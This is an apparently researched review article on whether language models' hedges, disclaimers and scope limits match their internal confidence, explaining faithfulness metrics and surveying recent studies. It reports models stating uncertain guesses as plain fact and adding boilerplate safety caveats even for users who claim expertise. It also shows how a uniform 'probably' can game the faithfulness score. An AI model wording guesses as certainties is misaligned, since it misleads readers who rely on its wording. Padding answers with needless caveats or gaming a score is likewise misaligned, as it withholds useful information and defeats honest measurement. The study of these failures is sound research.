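# Do the Caveats and Scope Limits in Model-Written Text Track the Model's Actual Uncertainty?

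## What is a caveat supposed to tell the reader?

A caveat is any wording that limits a claim. Large language models write caveats into their answers, summaries and research reports, ranging from a passing "probably" to a closing section on limitations. When a careful colleague writes "probably", readers usually infer some doubt, and they infer less when the word is missing. It is less clear whether the same inference holds for a language model. Researchers have studied this by comparing the wording of a model's answers with how consistently the model gives them, how often they are right, and how far the sources support them.

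To a question about whether magnesium helps with sleep, a model might answer:

> Magnesium probably helps some people fall asleep faster. It is always best to consult a healthcare professional before starting a supplement. The trials that found a benefit enrolled mostly older adults with insomnia. This summary rests on a small number of short studies.

"Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of one claim. A reader takes it to mean that the claim is less certain than those without a hedge. The advice to consult a professional is a boilerplate disclaimer, which would read the same whether the evidence on magnesium were strong or weak. The mention of older adults is a scope limit, which states who the finding applies to. A reader can check it by looking up who took part in the trials. The last sentence is written like the limitations section of a scientific paper, so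 a reader expects that someone has reviewed the evidence and picked out the weaknesses that matter most.

In the October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for "a concise disclaimer" on sensitive topics such as law, medicine and finance. The instruction depends on the topic, not on how uncertain the model is about the particular answer. One of OpenAI's sample answers, to a user who gets dizzy on standing up, hedges the diagnosis by describing the symptom as "typically the result of orthostatic hypotension", a drop in blood pressure. It then adds a disclaimer, recommending a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. OpenAI marks the diagnosis without either caveat as a violation.

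Such warnings seem to depend little on who is asking. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 50 harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. In some versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a physician or pharmacology researcher. These claims did not reduce the safety caveats.

### Where a model's confidence can show

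A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A sampling program then draws one, favouring likelier tokens, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "Barack Obama was born in", for example, "1961" might have a probability of 0.9 and "1962" a probability of 0.03. A more even spread of probability across several years would be the most direct sign of uncertainty.

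The probability a model assigns to an answer is an imperfect measure of its certainty, because one answer can be worded in many ways. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" split the probability between them even though they agree. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model the same question many times and counting how many answers contradict the first. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers for each question. If 8 of the 20 contradict the original answer, the model's intrinsic confidence in it is 0.6. When researchers call a model "sure" or "unsure", they usually mean a behavioural measure of this kind and don't assume that the model feels anything.

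As a language model turns input text into output probabilities, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can search these activations for signs of uncertainty that do not appear in the text the model writes.

Two stages of training shape a model's caveats. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, so it learns facts and ways of writing together. In preference training, people (or models standing in for them) compare answers, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer more often. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite growing evidence that pretrained models carry well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that later training degrades these signals, leaving the finished model more overconfident.

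A language model generates a hedge such as "probably" the same way it generates a date such as "1961", by computing a probability for each possible next token. Nothing in this procedure forces a hedge to appear when the probability is spread over competing answers. If the model does tend to hedge in those cases, it learned to do so in training.

### Three standards for a caveat

Whether the "probably" in the magnesium answer is a good hedge depends on what one compares it with.

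Faithfulness is agreement between the wording of a claim and the model's own confidence in it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva compare this intrinsic confidence with decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, and score the gap. Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often its claims are correct. Of the answers a model gives with "80% sure", about 80% should be true. Evidential fit is agreement between the strength and scope of a claim and what its sources support. It matters most in summaries and research reports, where the reader wants to know what the documents establish and has little need for the model's own views.

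Developers tend to ask for all of these together. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a single entry, headed "Calibrated", under which a model should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it is uncertain, and not convey beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". One wording can often meet all three requirements, but sometimes they conflict.

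In a 2024 thought experiment, Yona and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on conspiracy channels, so that it repeats some falsehood whenever anyone asks. A calibrated answer would need a heavy hedge, since claims of that sort are mostly false. But "I think so, but I'm really not sure" would misrepresent the model's confidence, which is total, judging by its behaviour. An answer faithful to that confidence would state the falsehood without a hedge and so mislead the reader about the world.

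Evidential fit can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a model summarises a trial in older adults with insomnia and writes that magnesium helps people sleep. The model may write this on every attempt, and it may even be true of people in general, but it claims more than the trial showed. A reader who relies on the summary cannot tell that it does.

Calibration also has a weakness, which Yona and colleagues stressed in 2026. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help a reader tell which answers are right. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

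### When the same wrong answer comes back every time

Ordinary models, like the conspiracy-trained one, can give the same wrong answer consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's standard answer to a question with 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

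Methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers can't detect self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, it separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Self-consistent errors seem to depend more on the particular model than on the question. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had made a self-consistent error.

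Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, describes the pattern in stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, and Ku writes that when they missed one, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. But Ku's counts for GPT-5 show that its answers varied on most of the questions it missed at the first attempt, since a majority vote over five attempts corrected 18 of roughly 28.

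How sure a model looks also depends on whether it reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after written reasoning, with identical parameters in both modes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of math problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. The models were wrong less often with reasoning on, but their remaining errors looked more like settled answers.

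A self-consistent error stated without hedging is faithful, because the model would give the same answer again, but it is still false. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge will remove them. Even a perfectly faithful model could therefore state falsehoods confidently, and a reader could not detect them from the wording.

### Needless hedging and missing hedging

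Judged by faithfulness alone, any claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** (repeated answers agree) | Faithful | Needless hedging |
| **Model unsure** (repeated answers conflict) | Missing hedging | Faithful |

Needless hedging makes sound information look doubtful, and readers who see enough of it learn to ignore all hedges. Missing hedging is more dangerous because it makes a guess look like a fact. For example, when Yona, Aharoni and Geva used an ordinary prompt to ask a model who wrote the screenplay for the film *The Dress*, it named Harold Pinter without qualification. When they added an instruction to express uncertainty, with some worked examples, it answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam". Nothing in the first answer indicated that the name would change so easily with the prompt.

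The model could instead say nothing when it is unsure, but the reader would then lose many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a model errs on 25% of questions and has a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, a value in line with published results. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also remove 52% of its correct ones, which the reader could keep if the model hedged accurately instead.

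Studies of hedging in real-world use often group answers by whether they are right, which differs from the grouping in the table. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge on 75.3% of wrong answers and a hedge on 11.1% of right ones, so a reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would have missed most of them. These percentages do not measure missing and needless hedging, because a wrong answer that the model would repeat every time is faithful without a hedge, and a lucky guess is faithful with one. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask questions repeatedly to measure consistency but did not, so how often each failure occurred is unknown.

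The caveat missing from an answer may be a scope limit rather than a hedge. The same team removed the detail that made questions answerable, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, they stated which chief, film or team they were assuming, or noted that context was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers. A scope limit such as "if you mean Geronimo" would have added a few words.

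### Reports or style

There are two hypotheses about why a model writes a caveat at a given point. The report hypothesis is that the caveat depends on uncertainty represented in the model's internal state. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) treat this kind of hedging as a training goal in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, where only the model's hedges change to match its existing beliefs. The style hypothesis is that a model writes caveats where similar text usually has them. People hedge out of politeness and convention as well as doubt, so a model trained on their writing could learn where hedges usually go without linking them to its own confidence.

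The two hypotheses predict different things when confidence and genre vary separately. Suppose a model answers one-line questions about films, all in the same format, and its repeated answers agree for some films but vary for others. If caveats report uncertainty, the model should hedge more on the films where its answers vary, whereas if they are a matter of style, the rate should be about the same for both groups. Now suppose the model states a fact it gives consistently in a quiz answer, an encyclopedia entry, the discussion section of a paper and a message to a patient. The report hypothesis predicts that it will be roughly as decisive in all four, and the style hypothesis predicts more hedging in the paper and the message. Real models may well respond to both confidence and genre, in which case the question is how much of the hedging each explains.

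A model could pass the film test without drawing on its internal state. Yona and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model might learn a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Because rare names and low confidence usually go together, the model would still hedge mostly on answers it was unsure of. To rule this out, researchers need to vary confidence without changing the question. They can compare two models that differ in whether they know the answer, or alter a model's activations directly and check whether its wording changes accordingly.

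Whether a caveat tracks the model's uncertainty may depend on the kind of caveat. OpenAI's topic rule makes some disclaimers a matter of style by design. A scope limit in a summary depends on the source document, and repeated sampling does not compare the summary with that document.

Even a genuine report of confidence may reflect something other than whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. He later showed them their answers and had them either pass each one to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that answered without written reasoning, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The median difference was only 0.02 for a measure built from token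 probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer. He studied confidence that models give on request, and an unprompted "probably" may work differently.

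## How can the match between a hedge and a model's confidence be measured?

Researchers need to put a hedge and a model's confidence on the same numerical scale to compare them. Yona and colleagues proposed a faithfulness score in 2024 that does this, and several later studies use it or a close variant.

### Scoring a single answer

Suppose a model writes, "*The Dress* is a Dutch film. I think Harold Pinter wrote it." The researchers first split this response into two assertions, one about the film's country and one about its writer. A second language model then gives each assertion a decisiveness score from 0 to 1, based only on its wording. The plain first sentence might get 1.0 and the "I think" sentence 0.6.

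Next, the judge checks each assertion against 20 further answers from the original model to find the model's intrinsic confidence. If 2 of the 20 answers name another country, the model's confidence in "Dutch" is 0.9. If 13 name another writer, its confidence in Pinter is 0.35.

The faithfulness of the response is then 1 minus the average gap between the two scores:

> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

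The gap is 0.1 for the country and 0.25 for the writer. The average gap is 0.175, so the faithfulness of the response is 0.825.

The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so hedging one claim too much cannot cancel out hedging another too little. For the same reason, the score doesn't show the direction of the error. In this example the model worded both claims too strongly, but a response that hedged both too much by the same amounts would also score 0.825.

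### Averaging over many answers

A simple average of these scores over a whole test can be misleading. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, and the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's confidence in it. Such a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would therefore score 0.9, even though it expressed no doubt about the answers it was least sure of.

Yona and colleagues' main summary score, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), corrects for this. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results. The score estimates how faithful the model's wording would be if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

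A model that always answers decisively gets 0.5 on this score. When its confidence is v, the gap is 1 − v, so its faithfulness is v, which averages 0.5 between 0 and 1. Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as their baseline.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the score. Suppose a model gives every answer a decisiveness of 0.5, for example by starting each claim with "the chances are about even that". The gap is 0 when its confidence is 0.5 and rises to 0.5 when its confidence is 0 or 1. The average gap is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75 even though its wording never changes. A model with a constant decisiveness of d scores 0.5 + d(1 − d).

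The best result in the 2024 study was 0.70, so a model that hedged every answer in the same way would have beaten every model tested. Adding "probably" to every answer might have been enough. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge an example in which a claim with "probably" had a decisiveness of 0.689. At that value, a model using this strategy would score 0.71.

Yona and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true if the level is set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, but a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 scores 0.67. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence, but under the formula such strategies can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. Current models score 0.5 to 0.7 in the same paper, so their scores alone cannot show that their hedges carry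 any information about their confidence. The models trained in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* scored 0.78 to 0.80 in one comparison, slightly better than constant hedging.

Most published criticism of the score concerns other faults. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this one in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, where they note that such metrics "do not penalize hedge repetition". They worry that training on the score could make a model's phrasing monotonous.

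Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, object to how cMFG treats empty bins. If a model's confidence is always above 0.6, six of the ten bins contain no answers. A researcher who enters 0.5 for each of them would give a perfectly faithful model a score of only 0.70. Gani and colleagues therefore average only over the model's actual range of confidence. This removes the penalty but raises the score of a model that hedges every claim equally. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that expresses 0.8 confidence in every claim has an average gap of 0.1 and scores 0.9.

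### Why the score needs a correlation beside it

A rank correlation measures whether a model's wording becomes more decisive as its confidence rises. It is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows both measures for some simple strategies, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| How the model words its answers | cMFG | Rank correlation with confidence |
|---|---|---|
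| Always fully decisive | 0.50 | Undefined, as wording never varies |
| Decisiveness of 0 or 1, by coin toss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Decisiveness drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always at 0.5 | 0.75 | Undefined, as wording never varies |
| Halfway between its confidence and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Exactly at its confidence | 1.00 | 1 |

Two of these strategies score 0.75, but readers can't learn from the first which answers the model is surer of, while the second ranks the answers perfectly but always sounds too confident. The correlation distinguishes the two strategies, but it would be misleading on its own because it would be as high for the overconfident model as for the perfectly faithful one.

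The correlation should also be calculated across individual answers. *MetaFaith* reports a correlation for each model, but it compares average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets. A model could hedge more on a hard dataset without hedging more on the answers it was unsure of.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on classification tasks. They compared these ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers. The correlation was 0.48 when they used averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but it averaged only 0.14 among individual answers.

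### Semantic entropy and token probability

Counting contradictions is only one way to turn repeated answers into a number. Semantic entropy is another. Researchers sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and estimate the probability p of each group. They then calculate:

> semantic entropy = −sum of p × log(p) over the groups

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. Four answers are "Canberra", four are "The capital is Canberra" and two are "Sydney". The first eight share a meaning, so the two groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50 using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra and 0.69 if they were split evenly between the two cities. Treating each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy to 1.05, because the model phrased the same answer in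 two ways.

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is the same whichever answer the reader sees. The contradiction measure gives a separate confidence for each answer, here 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. Semantic entropy can also exceed 1, so researchers cannot subtract it directly from a decisiveness score. Zhang and colleagues used it for open-ended questions and reported only correlations for those questions.

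The two methods can also differ in what they count as a different answer. The usual version of semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its answers about Barack Obama's birthplace between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii". "Hawaii" does not imply "Honolulu", so the answers form two groups and the model looks unsure. But neither answer contradicts the other, so the contradiction measure gives a confidence of 1.

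Token probability takes less compute to measure, because it needs only one generated answer. Researchers multiply or average the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote, or check how strongly its predictions favoured one token over the rest. They need access to those probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide. When the same answer can be worded in several ways, the measure also splits its probability between the wordings, as with the two versions of "Canberra".

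The measured match between wording and confidence can depend heavily on whether confidence is estimated from token probabilities or from repeated samples. Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. For each step, a judge scored how decisive the wording was, and the researchers estimated confidence in several ways. Across whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with the consistency of repeated samples. A third measure, which combines token probabilities with the model's activations, also matched the wording poorly from step to step.

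The choice of confidence measure can change whether a model appears too cautious or too bold. On a set of competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.91 by token probability and 0.73 by sampling, so it sounded too cautious by the first measure and too bold by the second. These levels depend partly on an arbitrary choice, since Gani and colleagues divided their raw token measure by 8 to fit it on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling is less likely to explain the difference between the correlations, because it mostly leaves the order of the values unchanged.

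Gani and colleagues point out that token probability depends on how the text is worded, so its closer match with hedging does not show that it measures the model's confidence better. A hesitant sentence may leave more plausible next words than a blunt one, which would lower the token probability even if the model would give the same answer when asked again.

*MetaFaith* contains a similar comparison for short answers. When Liu, Yona and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the whole answer instead of by sampling, the cMFG of one Qwen model on questions about lesser-known people and works fell from 0.52 to 0.13. The drop probably comes more from the score than from the model. A model that almost never hedges should get about 0.5 under any measure of confidence, as long as every bin contains answers. But the probability of a whole answer shrinks with each extra token, so most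 answers may have ended up in the lowest bins.

### Whose reading of "very likely" counts?

Yona and colleagues define decisiveness by what a reader would infer, but the reader in their experiments was a language model, Gemini Ultra. To check the model's scores, they added hedges to 100 answers and compared its scores with an online survey in which people gave probabilities for such phrases. The two generally agreed. Liu, Yona and colleagues repeated the check in 2025 with 300 answers and found that scores from the original method had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings. A new prompt and judge raised the correlation to 0.67.

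With a more recent judge, Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 for short answers but only 0.63 for longer texts, so a good match in short answers does not guarantee a good match in longer ones.

The instructions to the judge can themselves introduce errors. Both *MetaFaith* and Gani and colleagues used a prompt with an example sentence stating that there is little chance anyone other than a named novelist directed a certain film. The prompt scores this sentence at 0.129, as if it expressed strong doubt, but most readers would take it to mean that the novelist almost certainly directed the film.

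Human readers do not provide a simple standard either. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence and collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 answers. They discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level and kept only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but the filter would also have removed honest disagreement about what a phrase means.

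Tao and colleagues tested language models as judges on the answers that remained. GPT-5, using the 2024 scoring prompt, had a typical error of about 17 points on a 100-point scale, while a small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points. GPT-5's error is about as large as the average gap in the example of *The Dress*, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the mismatch researchers want to measure.

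A model may also use a phrase differently from how its readers understand it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, each with a value based on an average of 336 human ratings. "Toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They used an algorithm to find the values that best predicted whether a model's answers were correct. Models often used "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people take it to mean.

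The choice between human ratings and fitted values depends on the question. A reader who doesn't know the model's habits will understand "possible" as people usually do, so human ratings are the right standard for whether the wording misleads. The fitted values show how well a reader who does know those habits could judge from a phrase whether an answer is correct. If answers with "possible" were right 90% of the time and answers with "doubtful" 40% of the time, the hedges would be informative, even though ordinary readers would underestimate how often the first group was right. But Duan and colleagues fitted their values to correct and incorrect answers, so the values measure calibration rather than faithfulness.

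### What repeated sampling cannot detect

Besides missing self-consistent errors, repeated sampling can make refusals look like certainty. If a model replies "I don't know" to all 20 repeats of a question, the replies agree perfectly, so semantic entropy would be 0, the value for complete certainty. The error can be worse when a model mixes answers and refusals. Suppose it answers "Pinter" once and says it doesn't know in 20 further samples. None of those 20 replies contradicts "Pinter", so the 2024 formula, read literally, would assign that answer full confidence.

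Researchers handle refusals in conflicting ways. The judge prompt in *MetaFaith* gives a refusal a decisiveness of 1, whereas Tao and colleagues told their human raters to score it as 0. Yona and colleagues left out the questions that a model declined to answer, as did Liu, Yona and colleagues. With this approach, a model's refusals determine which questions are scored. In the 2024 study, models declined 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt and 10% when asked to express uncertainty. The extra refusals probably came from questions the models were less sure of, so the instruction to hedge may have removed from the test some of the questions where hedging mattered most.

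Longer texts are harder still, because each sample may contain different claims, and the measured confidence depends on how omissions are counted. Suppose a model writes a biography stating that its subject studied in Chicago. Of 20 more biographies it writes of the same person, 5 repeat this and 15 do not mention where the subject studied. Counting only contradictions gives a confidence of 1, because no sample contradicts the claim. Counting only the samples that support it gives 0.25. *MetaFaith* counts a sample as half consistent when the judge returns neither yes nor no, which would give 0.63 if the judge did so for all 15.

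Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, whose steps vary in number and order from one attempt to the next, which makes whole texts hard to compare. They kept everything up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. This measures how sure the model is given what it has already written, so if an early step contains a guess, the later steps that build on it can all look certain.

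## Do models hedge more when they are less sure?

In most tests so far, models hedge only slightly more when they are less sure. When they answer short factual questions, they rarely hedge unless the prompt tells them to. When told to hedge, they hedge many answers that they would give every time and still state many uncertain ones plainly.

In an early study, Yona and colleagues tested five leading models of 2024: three versions of Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from two collections. PopQA asks for simple facts, such as who directed a film or where a person was born, often about obscure subjects. Natural Questions consists of queries from real users. The researchers left out ambiguous questions so that any doubt would come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

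The models never hedged when an ordinary prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence. Yet on PopQA, even the most confident models contradicted their original answer in about a fifth of the repeated answers. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over levels of confidence, on which a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

Other prompts had mixed results. An instruction to give a less specific answer when unsure left the scores between 0.51 and 0.54. A direct instruction to hedge raised Gemini Ultra from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but left the smallest Gemini at 0.51. When the researchers added worked examples, Gemini Ultra fell to 0.53, while GPT-4 rose from 0.58 to 0.63. On Natural Questions, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt. For two of the best combinations of model and prompt, Yona and colleagues plotted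 each answer's decisiveness against the model's confidence in it and found only a weak correlation.

### The same test on newer models

In the published version of *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 19 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The datasets cover subjects including obscure facts, mathematics, school science, common sense and the detection of false statements. Each model answered under five prompts. One did not mention uncertainty, and the other four asked the model to express it in different ways.

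The table gives cMFG for some of the models, averaged over the ten datasets. The last column uses whichever prompt scored highest on each dataset.

| Model | No request to hedge | Best prompt per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 |
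| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |

When they weren't asked to hedge, the newer models behaved much like those of 2024. Their average decisiveness was close to 1, even for answers that varied widely from sample to sample.

Liu and colleagues interpret scores below 0.5 as worse than choosing a level of decisiveness at random. That may be too harsh, because gaps in a model's range of confidence can also lower the score. Tulu 3 scored 0.14 on one set of science questions, and its distribution of confidence may explain that low score as much as its wording does.

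Asking for hedges raised the averages by 0.06 to 0.18 for the models in the main results, but no single wording worked best for all of them. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the scores, so a user who writes one instruction for all purposes would get a smaller improvement.

Even so, the highest score any of these models reached on any dataset was 0.72, about what a model could get by adding "probably" to every answer. Much of the improvement could therefore come from models hedging more often, without getting much better at choosing which answers to hedge. Liu and colleagues also report that models often failed to hedge answers they were unsure of, even with the best prompts.

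Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family. With the best prompts, Qwen2.5 scored 0.62 at 72 billion parameters and 0.61 at 7 billion. Training after pretraining made more difference than size. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, scored higher than their base models.

Tulu 3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of this training, so the stages can be compared. With the best prompts, the model scored 0.52 after the first stage, 0.53 after the second and 0.55 after the last. With no request to hedge, it scored 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. The differences are small, but they suggest that the later stages made the model slightly better at hedging faithfully when asked and no more likely to do so on its own.

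The kind of question made no consistent difference to how faithful the models' wording was. Models were about as faithful on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, as on SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Faithful wording was also not closely related to calibration. For each model, Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG with how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and most correlations were below 0.25 in size. So a model's repeated answers can be a good guide to how often it is right even when its wording is not.

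### Ratings from 0 to 10

Asking models to rate their confidence as a number removes the need to interpret words like "probably", but the ratings still did not closely match token probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 30 open models, the average correlation between the two was only 0.14 across individual answers.

The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and included base and instruction-tuned versions. Eight of the ten tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. For example, the model judged whether a sentence was grammatical or whether two questions meant the same thing. The other two called for free-form answers.

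Instruction tuning had mixed effects on the eight tasks with fixed answers:

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and token probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of the ratings | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It was about 50% higher in the instruction-tuned models, which often gave high ratings to wrong answers. Their ratings were also further from their token probabilities. The correlation was slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

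These results do not fully agree with those of *MetaFaith*, in which instruction-tuned models expressed their own confidence more accurately than base models did. One study compared hedges with repeated answers, while the other compared ratings with token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the base models with two worked examples but gave the instruction-tuned models written directions, so training may not explain the whole difference between them.

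The stronger correlation between averages, taken over each combination of task, model and prompt, also differed by model type, at 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned ones. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer and rated most of their answers highly, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation.

The same narrow range of values helps explain the effect of model size. Small base models rated almost everything about 8 or 10. Larger base models varied their ratings more, and those ratings correlated more closely with their token probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, the correlation stayed flat or fell with size because the larger models' token probabilities were often close to 1.

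More varied ratings help only partly. In an analysis of all the settings, models with more widely spread ratings had higher correlations but also larger gaps between rating and probability. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that the ratings keep some of the information in the probabilities but lose much of it.

The ratings tended to follow the probabilities better on easier tasks, although the trend was not statistically reliable across all eight tasks. The clearest exception was Ruin Names, in which the model picks the funniest alteration of a name. Models did badly at it, yet their ratings and probabilities agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the altered names looked. If so, the ratings matched the model's confidence, but that confidence was based on familiarity rather than on which name was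 funniest.

The models also stated higher confidence when the researchers put criticism, praise or other text unrelated to the question before it, and their ratings followed their probabilities less closely. Telling the models to base their ratings on the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference.

A weak signal can still be useful when there are many answers to combine. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by a confidence rating from 0 to 10 raised accuracy to 78.3%, while a coarser scale of three verbal levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised it to 75.3%. The same signal is much less useful to a person who reads one answer with one rating.

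### Finding words for a known probability

A model might hedge badly because it does not use its own confidence, or because it cannot match words to probabilities. A researcher can test the matching separately by telling the model how uncertain something is and asking for a suitable phrase.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Each prompt described a system for forecasting an event, such as a flood, cancer or the northern lights, and listed 100 estimates of the event's probability (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". These are separate judgements. If all the estimates are close to 0.05, for example, a flood is very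 unlikely and the forecast is quite certain.

The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 by whether stronger phrases went with higher values, and deducted points for phrases a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood. It always used the same phrase when given the same estimates, and used progressively stronger phrases as the probability rose. Its choices were also close to the meanings experts give these phrases, with an average error of 0.08. The two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the researchers judged the rest poorly calibrated.

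No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast. GPT-5.4 got 0.37, and the lowest score was 0.07. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the estimates were. To check whether the models had trouble with the arithmetic, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave them the summary statistics directly. The scores did not improve, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing the words.

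The test itself accounts for part of these low scores. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined certainty by the number of imagined observations behind each forecast, from 50 to 950. But a reader of the list can see only how widely the estimates vary, and for the same number of observations they vary more around 50% than around 5%. When the researchers scored the answers by this spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and the larger Qwen3 model's to 0.54.

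The forecasts were also quite similar to one another. Under the formula that generated them, even the most scattered lists of forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A sensible person might never call such a forecast "completely uncertain", but models lost points for leaving phrases out. A model that used three of the seven phrases in perfect order could score at most 0.56 or 0.65, depending on which of two penalties applied. So cautious wording may have been more reasonable than the scores suggest. But a shorter list of five phrases did not help, and no model scored above 0.24 on certainty with it.

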